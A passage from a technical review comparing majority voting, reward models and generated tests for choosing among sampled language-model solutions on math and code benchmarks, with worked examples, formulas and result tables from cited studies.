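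On a test with 80 easier and 20 harder problems, the vote solves 80 and the reward model solves 68 + 6 = 74. With 40 easier and 60 harder problems, the vote solves 40 and the reward model solves 34 + 18 = 52. The winner changes because the mix of problems changes, although neither selector has improved or worsened. In this example, they tie when two-thirds of the problems are easier.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They sorted the MATH-500 problems into five levels by how many of ten attempts Qwen2.5-3B got right, with nine or ten correct counting as easiest and none or one as hardest. They then drew 128 samples per problem. Converting their percentages into numbers of problems gives:

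| Level | Problems | Solved by vote | Solved by Skywork-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 161 | 162 |
| 2 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| 3 | 56 | 45 | 39 |
| 4 | 65 | 32 | 38 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 7 | 23 |
| All | 500 | 327 | 339 |

The reward model solves ten fewer problems than the vote on the three easier levels and 22 more on the two harder ones. If these success rates held for other mixes of easier and harder problems, the vote would solve more overall once the easier levels made up more than about 77% of the problems, compared with 60% here. The pattern is the same on GSM8K, where the reward model solves 11 fewer problems on the easier levels and 14 more on the harder ones, for an overall lead of 3 problems in 500.

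When most samples agree on the right answer, a reward model that overrules the majority picks a wrong one. In slides for ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues describe the reward model as adding noise on easy questions. They also found that the highest-scoring wrong solutions usually have answers that few other samples share, so a majority vote would discard them.

However, measuring difficulty by how often the generator solves a problem exaggerates the reward model's strength on hard problems. The vote is almost bound to fail on problems the generator almost never solves, so the hardest level will always include many of the vote's failures. MATH also has its own five difficulty levels, which don't depend on any generator. With those, the vote still leads by 93% to 86% at the easiest level, but the chat reward model is only one point ahead at each of the two hardest, 62% to 61% and 38% to 37%.

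The mix of problems can't explain the ten-point loss on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions either. Llama solved 38% of MATH problems in a single attempt, compared with 46% for Qwen2.5-3B, so more of the problems were hard for Llama, which should have helped the reward model. Skywork-Reward must have been worse at judging Llama's solutions than Qwen's, much as InternLM2-7B handled some generators' mistakes worse than others' in the tests by Frick and colleagues. This Skywork-Reward model is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the two may miss the same errors, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

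A user doesn't know in advance which problems are hard, but can use the samples to help estimate difficulty. Of three measures that Li and colleagues tried, the number of different final answers tracked difficulty most closely. Their selection algorithm, CRISP, uses this number to decide when to stop and return the majority answer.

### Voting with models that reason at length

The generators in those experiments write fairly short solutions. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, solve many more competition problems on the first attempt, so any selector has less room to improve the results. Long reasoning might also make majority voting less accurate by leading a model to repeat the same mistake across samples.

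Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning switched on or off. Comparing each model with itself rules out differences in size and training. Each model made eight attempts at every problem in five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, Althoubi computed

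$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random have the same answer. In the first section's invented problem, six of the eight samples were wrong. Four gave 12, one gave 9 and one gave 20, so $C$ is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

Switching reasoning on raised the average $C$ of Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, and from 0.14 to 0.26 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. $C$ rose for both models on all five benchmarks. A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, and makes them on harder problems, which could by itself change $C$. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance,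 but a rise in all nine is hard to explain by chance.

Reasoning also made such problems rarer. Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its samples right on 80% of the AIME problems with reasoning off, but on only 17% with reasoning on. Across all the comparisons, reasoning shrank this group of problems by an average factor of 2.7. When most samples are right, it hardly matters whether the wrong ones agree with each other.

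The two effects roughly cancel. Althoubi also compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples added 1.1 points to single-answer accuracy for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models started at about 95%, and voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On AIME, where reasoning models had more room to improve, voting added 9.2 points for them and 4.7 for the others. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, mostly on problems where a single attempt often fails.

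Weighting the votes by signs of the model's own confidence, such as the probability it gave to its answer, didn't help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and the weighted vote was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of them. The two votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could rarely have improved the result.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, likewise found that voting beat almost every more elaborate method, including best-of-N, for two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model scored its own solutions, so the result is only weak evidence about separately trained reward models.

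### Newer reward models on AIME problems

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, compared voting with newer general-purpose reward models on solutions by reasoning models. They took five samples for each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and the 30 from 2025, and averaged the results over 16 trials. The reward models were INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of which led the RewardBench ranking at the time. The table gives accuracies in percent, and its last two columns give the share of the gap recovered.

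| Generator | AIME | Random | INF-ORM | Vote | Oracle | INF-ORM's share | Vote's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2024 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 24% | 62% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2024 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 43% | 55% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | 64.0 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 31% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2024 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 65% | 82% |
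| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2025 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 92.7 | 50% | 41% |

The vote beat INF-ORM in five of the six rows. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored within 1.3 points of INF-ORM in every row, so using one of them instead would have changed little. All of these reward models beat a random choice.

Only two of the differences between INF-ORM and the majority vote are larger than the reported margins of error. Both favour the vote, and they occur for GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning on the 2025 problems. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the two selectors score about the same. The margins cover only random variation in which samples each trial drew. Each exam has 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and another year's exam could give somewhat different results.

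On MATH-500, majority voting over five samples from GPT-OSS-20B reached 95.3%, only 0.3 points below the oracle's 95.6%. INF-ORM reached 94.2%, and a random choice reached 93.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks correct answers far better than its predecessor did, but generators have also improved, and their most common answer is now right more often.

Komiyama and colleagues also worked out how far voting can go. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer that the generator is most likely to give. If $p_q(a)$ is the probability that the generator answers $a$ to problem $q$, and $g_q$ is the correct answer, the accuracy over a set of problems $Q$ approaches

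$$A_\infty=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\Big[p_q(g_q)>\max_{a\neq g_q}p_q(a)\Big]$$

This limit, estimated from at least 80 samples per problem, is 90% on AIME 2025 for GPT-OSS-20B, 83% for Phi-4-reasoning and 90% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, so all three can still improve beyond five samples. The number of samples can also vary by problem. On MATH-500, a rule that stopped sampling once the leading answer was sufficiently certain matched a fixed ten samples using three on average.

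A majority vote fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. GPT-OSS-20B answered problem 13 of AIME 2025 correctly in only 17 of 85 attempts, but the vote still picked the right answer, 204, because the wrong answers were scattered. On problem 30 the model was right in 14 of 85 attempts, but it gave the wrong answer 188 more often than the correct 240. More samples would make the vote more likely to pick 188. The vote also fails on problem 14, which had 3 correct attempts, and on problem 15, which had none. Even a perfect reward model, which would pick a correct attempt whenever there was one, would solve only 29 of the 30 problems, two more than the vote.

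## On code, how do reward models compare with running the program?

A majority vote over the text of programs finds few matches, because even a different variable name makes two correct programs count as different answers. In the 2024 tests by Yuan and colleagues, with 16 programs per problem from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a majority vote solved 40.9% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 39.6% for a random choice.

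Unlike a written derivation, a program can be run, so a selector can run all the candidates on the same inputs, group those whose outputs match on every input, and pick from the largest group. This requires only inputs, not correct outputs, so it works on problems nobody has solved yet. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, first discarded the programs that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then ran the rest on inputs generated by another model and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. It could submit up to ten programs per problem, which is easier than picking one.

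Grouping programs by output has the same weakness as majority voting on math, because programs that share a mistake can form the largest group. Tests that include the expected output can catch a shared mistake, but a person or a model has to produce those outputs correctly.

### Four programs and three tests

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list. A generator writes four programs. Programs A and B are correct but written differently, C doesn't remove repeated values, and D returns the smallest value. A model also writes three tests, each with an input and an expected output. The third test is faulty because its expected output for [7, 7, 4] is 7, when the correct output is 4.

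| Program | [3, 1, 2] → 2 | [5, 9] → 5 | [7, 7, 4] → 7 (faulty) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| B (correct) | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| C (keeps repeats) | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| D (returns smallest) | fail | pass | fail | 1 |

To select by generated tests, one runs every program on every test and records the results in a matrix, with $B_{jl}=1$ if program $j$ passes test $l$ and 0 otherwise. The score of a program is the sum of its row:

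$$R_j=\sum_{l=1}^{m}B_{jl}$$

Program C wins here, although it is wrong. The correct programs, A and B, both fail the faulty test, while C passes it because it makes the same mistake. If the test had expected 4, A and B would have won with three passes each, against two each for C and D.

Grouping by output would have picked correctly here. A and B both return 2, 5 and 4 on the three inputs, and no other two programs agree on all three. CodeT, another method from 2022, combines the two ideas by multiplying the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass. The group of A and B scores 2 × 2 = 4, and C scores 1 × 3 = 3. But if the generator had written a second program with C's mistake, C's group would have scored 2 × 3 = 6, and CodeT would have picked a wrong program.

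### How many tests can be wrong?

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out when counting passed tests favours correct programs. Their method, CURE, trains one language model to write both programs and tests.

Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is right. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. A wrong program passes a right test with probability $p_{01}$ and a wrong test with probability $p_{00}$. The correct program's average lead per test is then

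$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Adding tests makes the correct program increasingly likely to outscore the wrong one if $\mu$ is positive, and less likely to if $\mu$ is negative.

Wrong tests do limited harm because a wrong program passes a wrong test only if both contain the same mistake. In one CURE experiment, wrong programs passed 36.5% of the right tests but only 9.1% of the wrong ones. At those rates, $\mu$ is positive if more than about one test in eight is right. This helps explain why even poor testers are useful. Only 28.6% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, were right, but using them to choose among its programs raised its accuracy from 26.9% to 32.6%.

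Wrong tests do much more harm on problems with a yes-or-no answer. There is only one wrong answer, so a program that gets an input wrong always agrees with a test that expects the wrong answer on that input. For a program that errs on a share $f$ of inputs, $p_{01}=1-f$ and $p_{00}=f$, so $\mu=f(2p_u-1)$, and more than half the tests have to be right for counting to work. Wang and colleagues mention yes-or-no problems and ambiguous problem statements as cases where counting can fail. An ambiguous statement also breaks the assumption that tests err independently, because a model that misreads the problem will repeat the misreading across its tests, and probably in its programs too.

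The formula for $\mu$ compares one correct program with one wrong program, but a selector has to reject all the wrong ones. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derived a minimum test accuracy $p$ for $N$ programs and $M$ sets of tests:

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{1+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}\ln\!\big(\tfrac{1-q}{1-q'}N\big)}}{1+c}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that any one program is correct, $q'$ is the desired probability of picking a correct program, and $c$ is the share of a program's branches that the tests run. If $q$ is 30%, $q'$ is 90%, and $c$ is 90%, then choosing among eight programs with 16 sets of tests requires the tests to be 90% accurate. With 100 sets, 68% accuracy is enough, but choosing among 1,000 programs raises the requirement to 75%.

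These requirements are far stricter than one right test in eight because the formula uses the worst case, in which wrong programs pass every wrong test ($p_{00} = 1$ in CURE's notation).

Tests can also be correct but miss a program's flaws. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-written problem about arranging flowers, whose input $n$ can be as large as 30. Its tests stop at $n=9$, probably because the model-written solutions that supplied the expected outputs didn't agree on larger inputs. A program that tries every arrangement passes all these tests but would run out of time on larger inputs.

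### What better tests add

CURE trains its test-writing model to avoid these two kinds of failure. A test gets a positive reward only if every correct program passes it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs that fail it. During training, a program counts as correct if it passes the problem's existing tests.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of test quality separately from program quality. They had GPT-4o-mini write 16 programs per problem, then selected among them using 16 tests written by either GPT-4o-mini or ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, a small model trained with CURE. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

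| Method | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 80.1 | 44.3 | 12.0 |
| Best of 16, own tests | 81.5 | 50.7 | 13.5 |
| Best of 16, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests | 86.1 | 56.8 | 21.2 |

On LiveCodeBench, the specialised model's tests roughly doubled the gain from selection, from 6.4 points to 12.5. On the hard contest problems of CodeForces, they added 9.2 points, while GPT-4o-mini's own tests added only 1.5. The larger GPT-4o, writing one program per problem, solved 48.7% of LiveCodeBench. For about the same API fee, sampling 16 programs per problem from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and selecting well did better.

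More accurate tests don't always help this much. CURE raised the share of correct tests that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for LiveCodeBench from 36% to 81%. But selecting programs with the model's tests added 11.6 points before training and 10.0 after, when the starting point was higher. On CodeForces, the same training raised selection's gain from 5.2 points to 13.8. Once enough tests are correct, the remaining errors may come mostly from wrong programs that pass correct tests, and making more of the tests correct doesn't remove those errors.

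### Reward models that only read the code

A chat reward model scores a program without running it. Most of the 2024 models did this poorly in Frick and colleagues' pairwise comparisons on MBPP-Plus. But Yuan and colleagues found that Starling-RM-34B picked correct programs more often than chance on two code benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with programs from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

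| Selector | HumanEval, 8 samples | HumanEval, 16 samples | MBPP, 8 samples | MBPP, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.2 | 39.6 | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Majority vote | 42.1 | 40.9 | 36.6 | 37.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 49.4 | 45.7 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 47.6 | 47.0 | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| Oracle | 88.4 | 92.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |

Starling-RM-34B's score on HumanEval fell from 49.4% to 45.7% when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. Yuan and colleagues call this drop severe, but it amounts to six of the benchmark's 164 problems. The reward model stayed well above random choice on HumanEval and did worse than random choice only on competition math.

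The larger problem on HumanEval is that neither reward model does much better than a random choice. With 16 samples, Starling-RM-34B closes 11% of the gap between a random choice and the oracle, and Eurus-RM-7B closes 14%. The samples included a correct program for nearly every problem, but both reward models chose an incorrect one about half the time. On MBPP, where the oracle's accuracy is much lower, Starling-RM-34B closes 36% of the gap and Eurus-RM-7B closes 48%.

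*CodeScaler* compares newer reward models with generated tests. For each problem, ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, another model trained with CURE, wrote eight programs and, for the CURE method, eight tests. Selecting programs with CURE's tests solved 43.63% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 41.29% for CodeScaler, the paper's own reward model, and 37.7% for the general reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

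In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same generator solved 31.2% of a different selection of LiveCodeBench problems with a single program for each. If a random choice would be roughly as accurate here, the general reward model improved on it by about half as much as the tests did, and CodeScaler by about 80% as much. CodeScaler scored 2.3 points below the tests, a difference of only a handful of problems that could be due to chance.

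CodeScaler began as that same Skywork model, so comparing the two shows what further training on checked programs adds. Zhu and colleagues collected programs that a Qwen model wrote while learning to solve DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check a program against the question. They trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Its labels reflect correctness, so CodeScaler is an outcome reward model built on a chat reward model.

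Zhu and colleagues also tested AceCodeRM-7B, an earlier reward model for code. The table shows the average best-of-8 accuracy on five code benchmarks and the average score on RM-Bench, which tests reward models on pairs of responses.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 81.4 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.2 | 78.8 |
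| CodeScaler-4B | 39.8 | 82.9 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.2 | 84.1 |

Although AceCodeRM was trained on code, it selected solutions slightly less well than the general Skywork model. Its training counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests, but this loose threshold probably explains little of the gap. When Zhu and colleagues trained a version of CodeScaler with a similar threshold of 70%, its average fell by only 0.2 points. AceCodeRM's training also relied on tests written by a model, which may have mislabelled more programs.

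CodeScaler-4B beats the Skywork model on RM-Bench but picks worse programs, another case in which a benchmark of pairs fails to predict selection.

Reward models are clearly faster. With eight programs and eight tests, CURE has to write the tests and then run programs 64 times per problem, while a reward model reads each program once. On 467 CodeForces problems and a single A100 graphics processor, writing the tests took 979 seconds and running them took 517, while CodeScaler scored all the programs in 146 seconds. That is 3.2 seconds per problem against 0.31, a tenfold difference. Neither figure includes the time to write the eight programs, so the whole process is less than ten times faster, and many users would accept three extra seconds for a better program.

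### Showing a judge what the program did

A selector can both read a program and run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, tested whether language models judge code better when they can see the results of running it. They collected about 4,700 votes from people who had compared two programs after running them. They then asked 15 language models to predict each vote, first from the code alone and then with error messages, printed output or screenshots as well. The models could pick either program or a tie.

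Thirteen of the 15 models agreed with the voters more often when they saw the execution results. GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best judge with the results, went from 58.7% to 66.2%. The two exceptions were versions of the vision model InternVL3, the larger of which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. But both improved on problem-solving tasks, and their agreement fell most on websites, games and other visual work. They may have had trouble with the screenshots rather than with execution results in general.

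The votes record preferences, not correctness. The voters had also seen the programs run, so a judge who sees the same results should agree with them more often. The experiment covers only language models that give a verdict in words, so it doesn't show whether a reward model that outputs a single score would benefit from seeing the results.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, measured the correctness of programs in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. Nine generators each wrote ten programs for every problem in two benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy. "One attempt" means the generator's nearly deterministic answer, not a random sample.

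| Selector | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| CodeT, generator's own tests | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| CodeT, GPT-5's tests | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Code-DiTing-7B, a judge that reads the code | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| EAHC (tests and judge combined) | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Oracle | 71.3 | 77.8 |

CodeT recovered only 4% of the gap on VerilogEval-v2 when the generators wrote their own tests, compared with 30% when GPT-5 wrote them. Even with GPT-5's tests, CodeT could lower accuracy. GPT-5 solved 85.9% of the problems in one attempt but only 78.2% when CodeT chose among its ten programs.

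Yang and colleagues' method, EAHC, recovers 64% of the gap on VerilogEval-v2 and 61% on ResBench. One model writes tests, and another reads each program and judges whether it is correct. EAHC then groups the programs that behave identically on the tests and gives each group a single judgement, so it can't accept one program and reject another that gave the same results. The final score combines this judgement with the share of tests passed. Yang and colleagues trained both models specifically for Verilog, so some of the lead over CodeT comes from better tests and a better judge. Still, on average, removing the judge lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removing the tests lowered it by 5.8.

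EAHC withholds the test results from the judge until the final score. When Yang and colleagues showed the judge these results first, accuracy fell because the judge tended to repeat them. This seems to contradict *BigCodeArena*, but a screenshot or an error message shows what a program did, while a failed generated test may only show that the test was wrong.

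## What happens with hundreds or thousands of samples?

Most experiments described so far drew 32 or fewer samples per problem. In 2024, Brown and colleagues had two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, attempt each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems 10,000 times. They then picked answers by majority vote, by highest ArmoRM score, and by a vote weighted by ArmoRM scores.

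With 100 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct solution to 82.9% of the 128 MATH problems. With 10,000 samples, it did so for 98.44%, or 126 problems. The three selection methods barely improved with the extra samples. The largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%, about one more problem. The gap between that method's accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct sample widened from 42 to 57 percentage points.

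Brown and colleagues are inconsistent about where the plateau begins. They put it beyond several hundred samples in the abstract, at around 100 in the main text, and below 100 in the caption to the curves. The MATH figures fit the lower numbers, since a method that gains one problem between 100 and 10,000 samples has nearly stopped improving by 100. Each point on the curves is an average over 100 random subsets of the samples, but there is only one subset of size 10,000, so a gain of one problem at the last point could easily be noise.

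Coverage, by contrast, rose so smoothly that Brown and colleagues could often fit it with a simple formula, in which $c$ is coverage, $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants:

$$c\approx e^{a k^{b}}$$

A curve of this form through the two MATH figures passes 95% at 1,000 samples. Even Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, went from solving 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample to covering 57% with 10,000. But a selector would have had to reject about 370 of its wrong solutions for each correct one. Coverage stayed lower on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. The small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, and none of the Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

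### When a program does the checking

On tasks with an automatic check, higher coverage led to higher accuracy. SWE-bench Lite consists of real issues from software projects on GitHub, and a change counts as resolving an issue if it passes the project's unit tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. With only five attempts per issue, the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% with one attempt per issue for $51.

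The 56% is an oracle score because the same tests were used to pick the successful attempt and to grade it. A developer could match it only if they had equally good tests before the fix was written.

### A verifier that got worse after 400 samples

An older experiment shows that a reward model trained on checked solutions need not keep improving as samples are added, although the ArmoRM results might suggest it would. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced both the GSM8K problems and an outcome reward model for them, which they called a verifier. They first trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model of the same size to predict, after every token, whether the solution would be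 correct.

The verifier's picks from 100 solutions by the 6-billion-parameter generator were slightly more accurate than single answers from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. Accuracy rose up to 400 samples and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues plot this curve without stating the accuracies, and they used 100 samples in most experiments because that captured most of the benefit. This verifier was trained on checked answers, so accuracy can fall with more samples even when the scorer is not a chat reward model.

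Beyond 400 samples, the verifier's single highest score had become a poor guide, but its top-scoring solutions were still informative as a group. With 100 samples, a majority vote among the top three to five solutions worked best. With 3,200 samples, the best vote was among roughly the top 30.

### Telling a plateau from a decline

A selector's accuracy may still be rising at the largest number of samples tested, it may have levelled off, or it may have peaked and fallen. To tell these apart, one needs the average accuracy at each number of samples, which researchers can compute from a single large set. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort the $K$ samples for a problem from lowest to highest score and average over every possible draw of $N$ samples. Let $g_{(j)}$ be 1 if the sample at position $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected accuracy of best-of-N is then

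$$A_N=\sum_{j=N}^{K} w_j\,g_{(j)},\qquad w_j=\binom{j-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that sample $j$ has the highest score among $N$ samples drawn without replacement. In the first section's invented problem, the two correct solutions had the second- and third-highest of eight scores, below one overrated wrong solution. The formula gives:

| Samples | Best-of-N | Oracle |
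|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 39% | 46% |
| 3 | 45% | 64% |
| 4 | 43% | 79% |
| 6 | 25% | 96% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

Best-of-N accuracy peaks at three samples and then falls, because drawing more samples makes the overrated solution more likely to appear. An experiment averages many such curves, some rising and some falling, so accuracy on individual problems can change a lot even when the average is flat.

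Noise can also make a flat curve appear to peak and fall. Gui and colleagues therefore count a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero, after adjusting for having chosen the peak by looking at the curve.

### Newer reward models with up to 512 samples

Gui and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and the GSM8K test set. Four general reward models scored the solutions: three small Skywork-Reward-V2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 reward model. With the question and solution presented normally, none of the eight accuracy curves, one for each reward model on each dataset, showed a statistically supported decline. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model was most accurate with all 256 samples. Tulu's accuracy peaked at 64 samples and then fell by half a point, well within the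 margin of error.

Tulu's accuracy did decline when Gui and colleagues left out the question and presented the solution as if a user had written it, peaking at four samples and falling 6 points by 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder while keeping the normal chat layout removed most of this drop, and the rest was within the margin of error. The missing question therefore can't explain the decline by itself. A mistake in formatting the input could make a sound reward model appear to fail at large numbers of samples.

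In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger declines. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 solutions per problem and picked one with a reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that collected and ranked chatbot conversations. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On MATH-500, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell when either of two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models picked the solution.

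Part of this decline may come from answer formatting. An accuracy of 11.5% on MATH-500 is strangely low, given that Qwen2.5-3B, a model of similar size, solved 46% of the problems in single attempts in Li and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues' example prompt requires the final number to follow a fixed marker. In one example, the reply that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wordy, wrong, and missing the marker. If the grader rejected every reply without the marker, some of the accuracy was lost because the reward model gave high scores to replies that ignored the format, rather than to replies with bad mathematics. A user who needs answers in a fixed format would still be worse off.

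Both studies tested a Skywork model built on Llama-3.2-1B. Its performance on GSM8K declined in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but Gui and colleagues' results did not support a decline on the same benchmark. The studies used different generators, prompts and numbers of samples, any of which could explain the difference. It is therefore hard to attribute a decline to a reward model alone.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with four generators, including the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They doubled the number of samples until accuracy changed by less than one point, which in most cases happened by 128. They also report the average best number of samples for individual problems divided by the best number for the whole benchmark. This ratio can be used to estimate roughly where some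 accuracy curves peak. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), it is 4.41. The largest number tested was 128, so the average can't exceed 128, and the best number for the benchmark is at most 128/4.41, or about 29.

The ratio exceeds 1 in five of the 84 combinations of generator, benchmark and selector, which means that overall accuracy peaked before 128 samples. All five use the reward model on contest mathematics, which suggests that the reward model is more prone to early peaks than the vote or the oracle. But the ratio doesn't measure how far accuracy fell afterwards, and contest sets are small, so these cases could be plateaus.

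For reward models trained on math, the effect of drawing more samples can depend heavily on the training labels. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) compared such models in beam search, where the reward model repeatedly discards weak partial solutions while the generator is still writing. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, raising the number of initial samples from 4 to 100 lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 23.0% for a conventional process reward model. For a model trained to predict how much a partial solution helps other models finish the problem, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 73.6%. The reward model influences each solution many times in beam search, so its mistakes probably reduce accuracy more than they would in best-of-N.

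A selection method can keep improving with more samples and still do worse than majority voting. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) scored up to 64 solutions by how concentrated the generator's own probabilities were. The method improved with more samples, but on math problems with clear final answers it did worse than a majority vote over the same number. Some papers report too little to show any trend. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives one average across the results for 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples, so performance could have risen, stayed flat or fallen as samples were added.

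### How far the tests reach

The table classifies the best-of-N curves for reward models. "Rise" means that accuracy was highest at the largest number of samples tested.

| Source | Generator | Scorer | Benchmark | Largest N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and 70B | ArmoRM | GSM8K, MATH | 10,000 | Plateau from about 100 |
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3 6B, trained on GSM8K | Verifier trained on checked solutions | GSM8K | Over 400 | Decline after 400 |
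| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | OpenAssistant | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 512 | Decline |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork-V2 0.6B and 1B | GSM8K | 512 | Decline |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork-V2 4B | MATH-500 | 256 | Rise |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu-3 8B | MATH-500 | 256 | Plateau from about 64 |
| Gui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | All four reward models | GSM8K | 256 | No supported decline |
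| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Skywork-V2 | AMC | 128 | Peak by 29, later drop uncertain |

None of these experiments tests a recent general reward model on thousands of samples from a recent generator. ArmoRM, from 2024, is the only chat reward model in the table tested on more than 512 samples. Kim and colleagues had their 14 reward models choose among up to 1,024 solutions, but they summarize each curve as one number, $\gamma$. The newest generator in the table is Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and its curves end at 128 samples. Komiyama and colleagues compared reward models with voting for a larger reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, but used only five samples.

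There is even less evidence for code at this scale. The code experiments with general reward models described earlier used at most 32 programs per problem. Yet Gui and colleagues found that the clearest failures within 32 samples were all on code.

Waiting time is not a serious obstacle to using more samples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, generating 128 samples in parallel took only about two to three times as long as generating one. But results at these numbers can't safely be extended to thousands. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in how often the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of samples is correct, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most

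$$1-(1-\delta)^N$$

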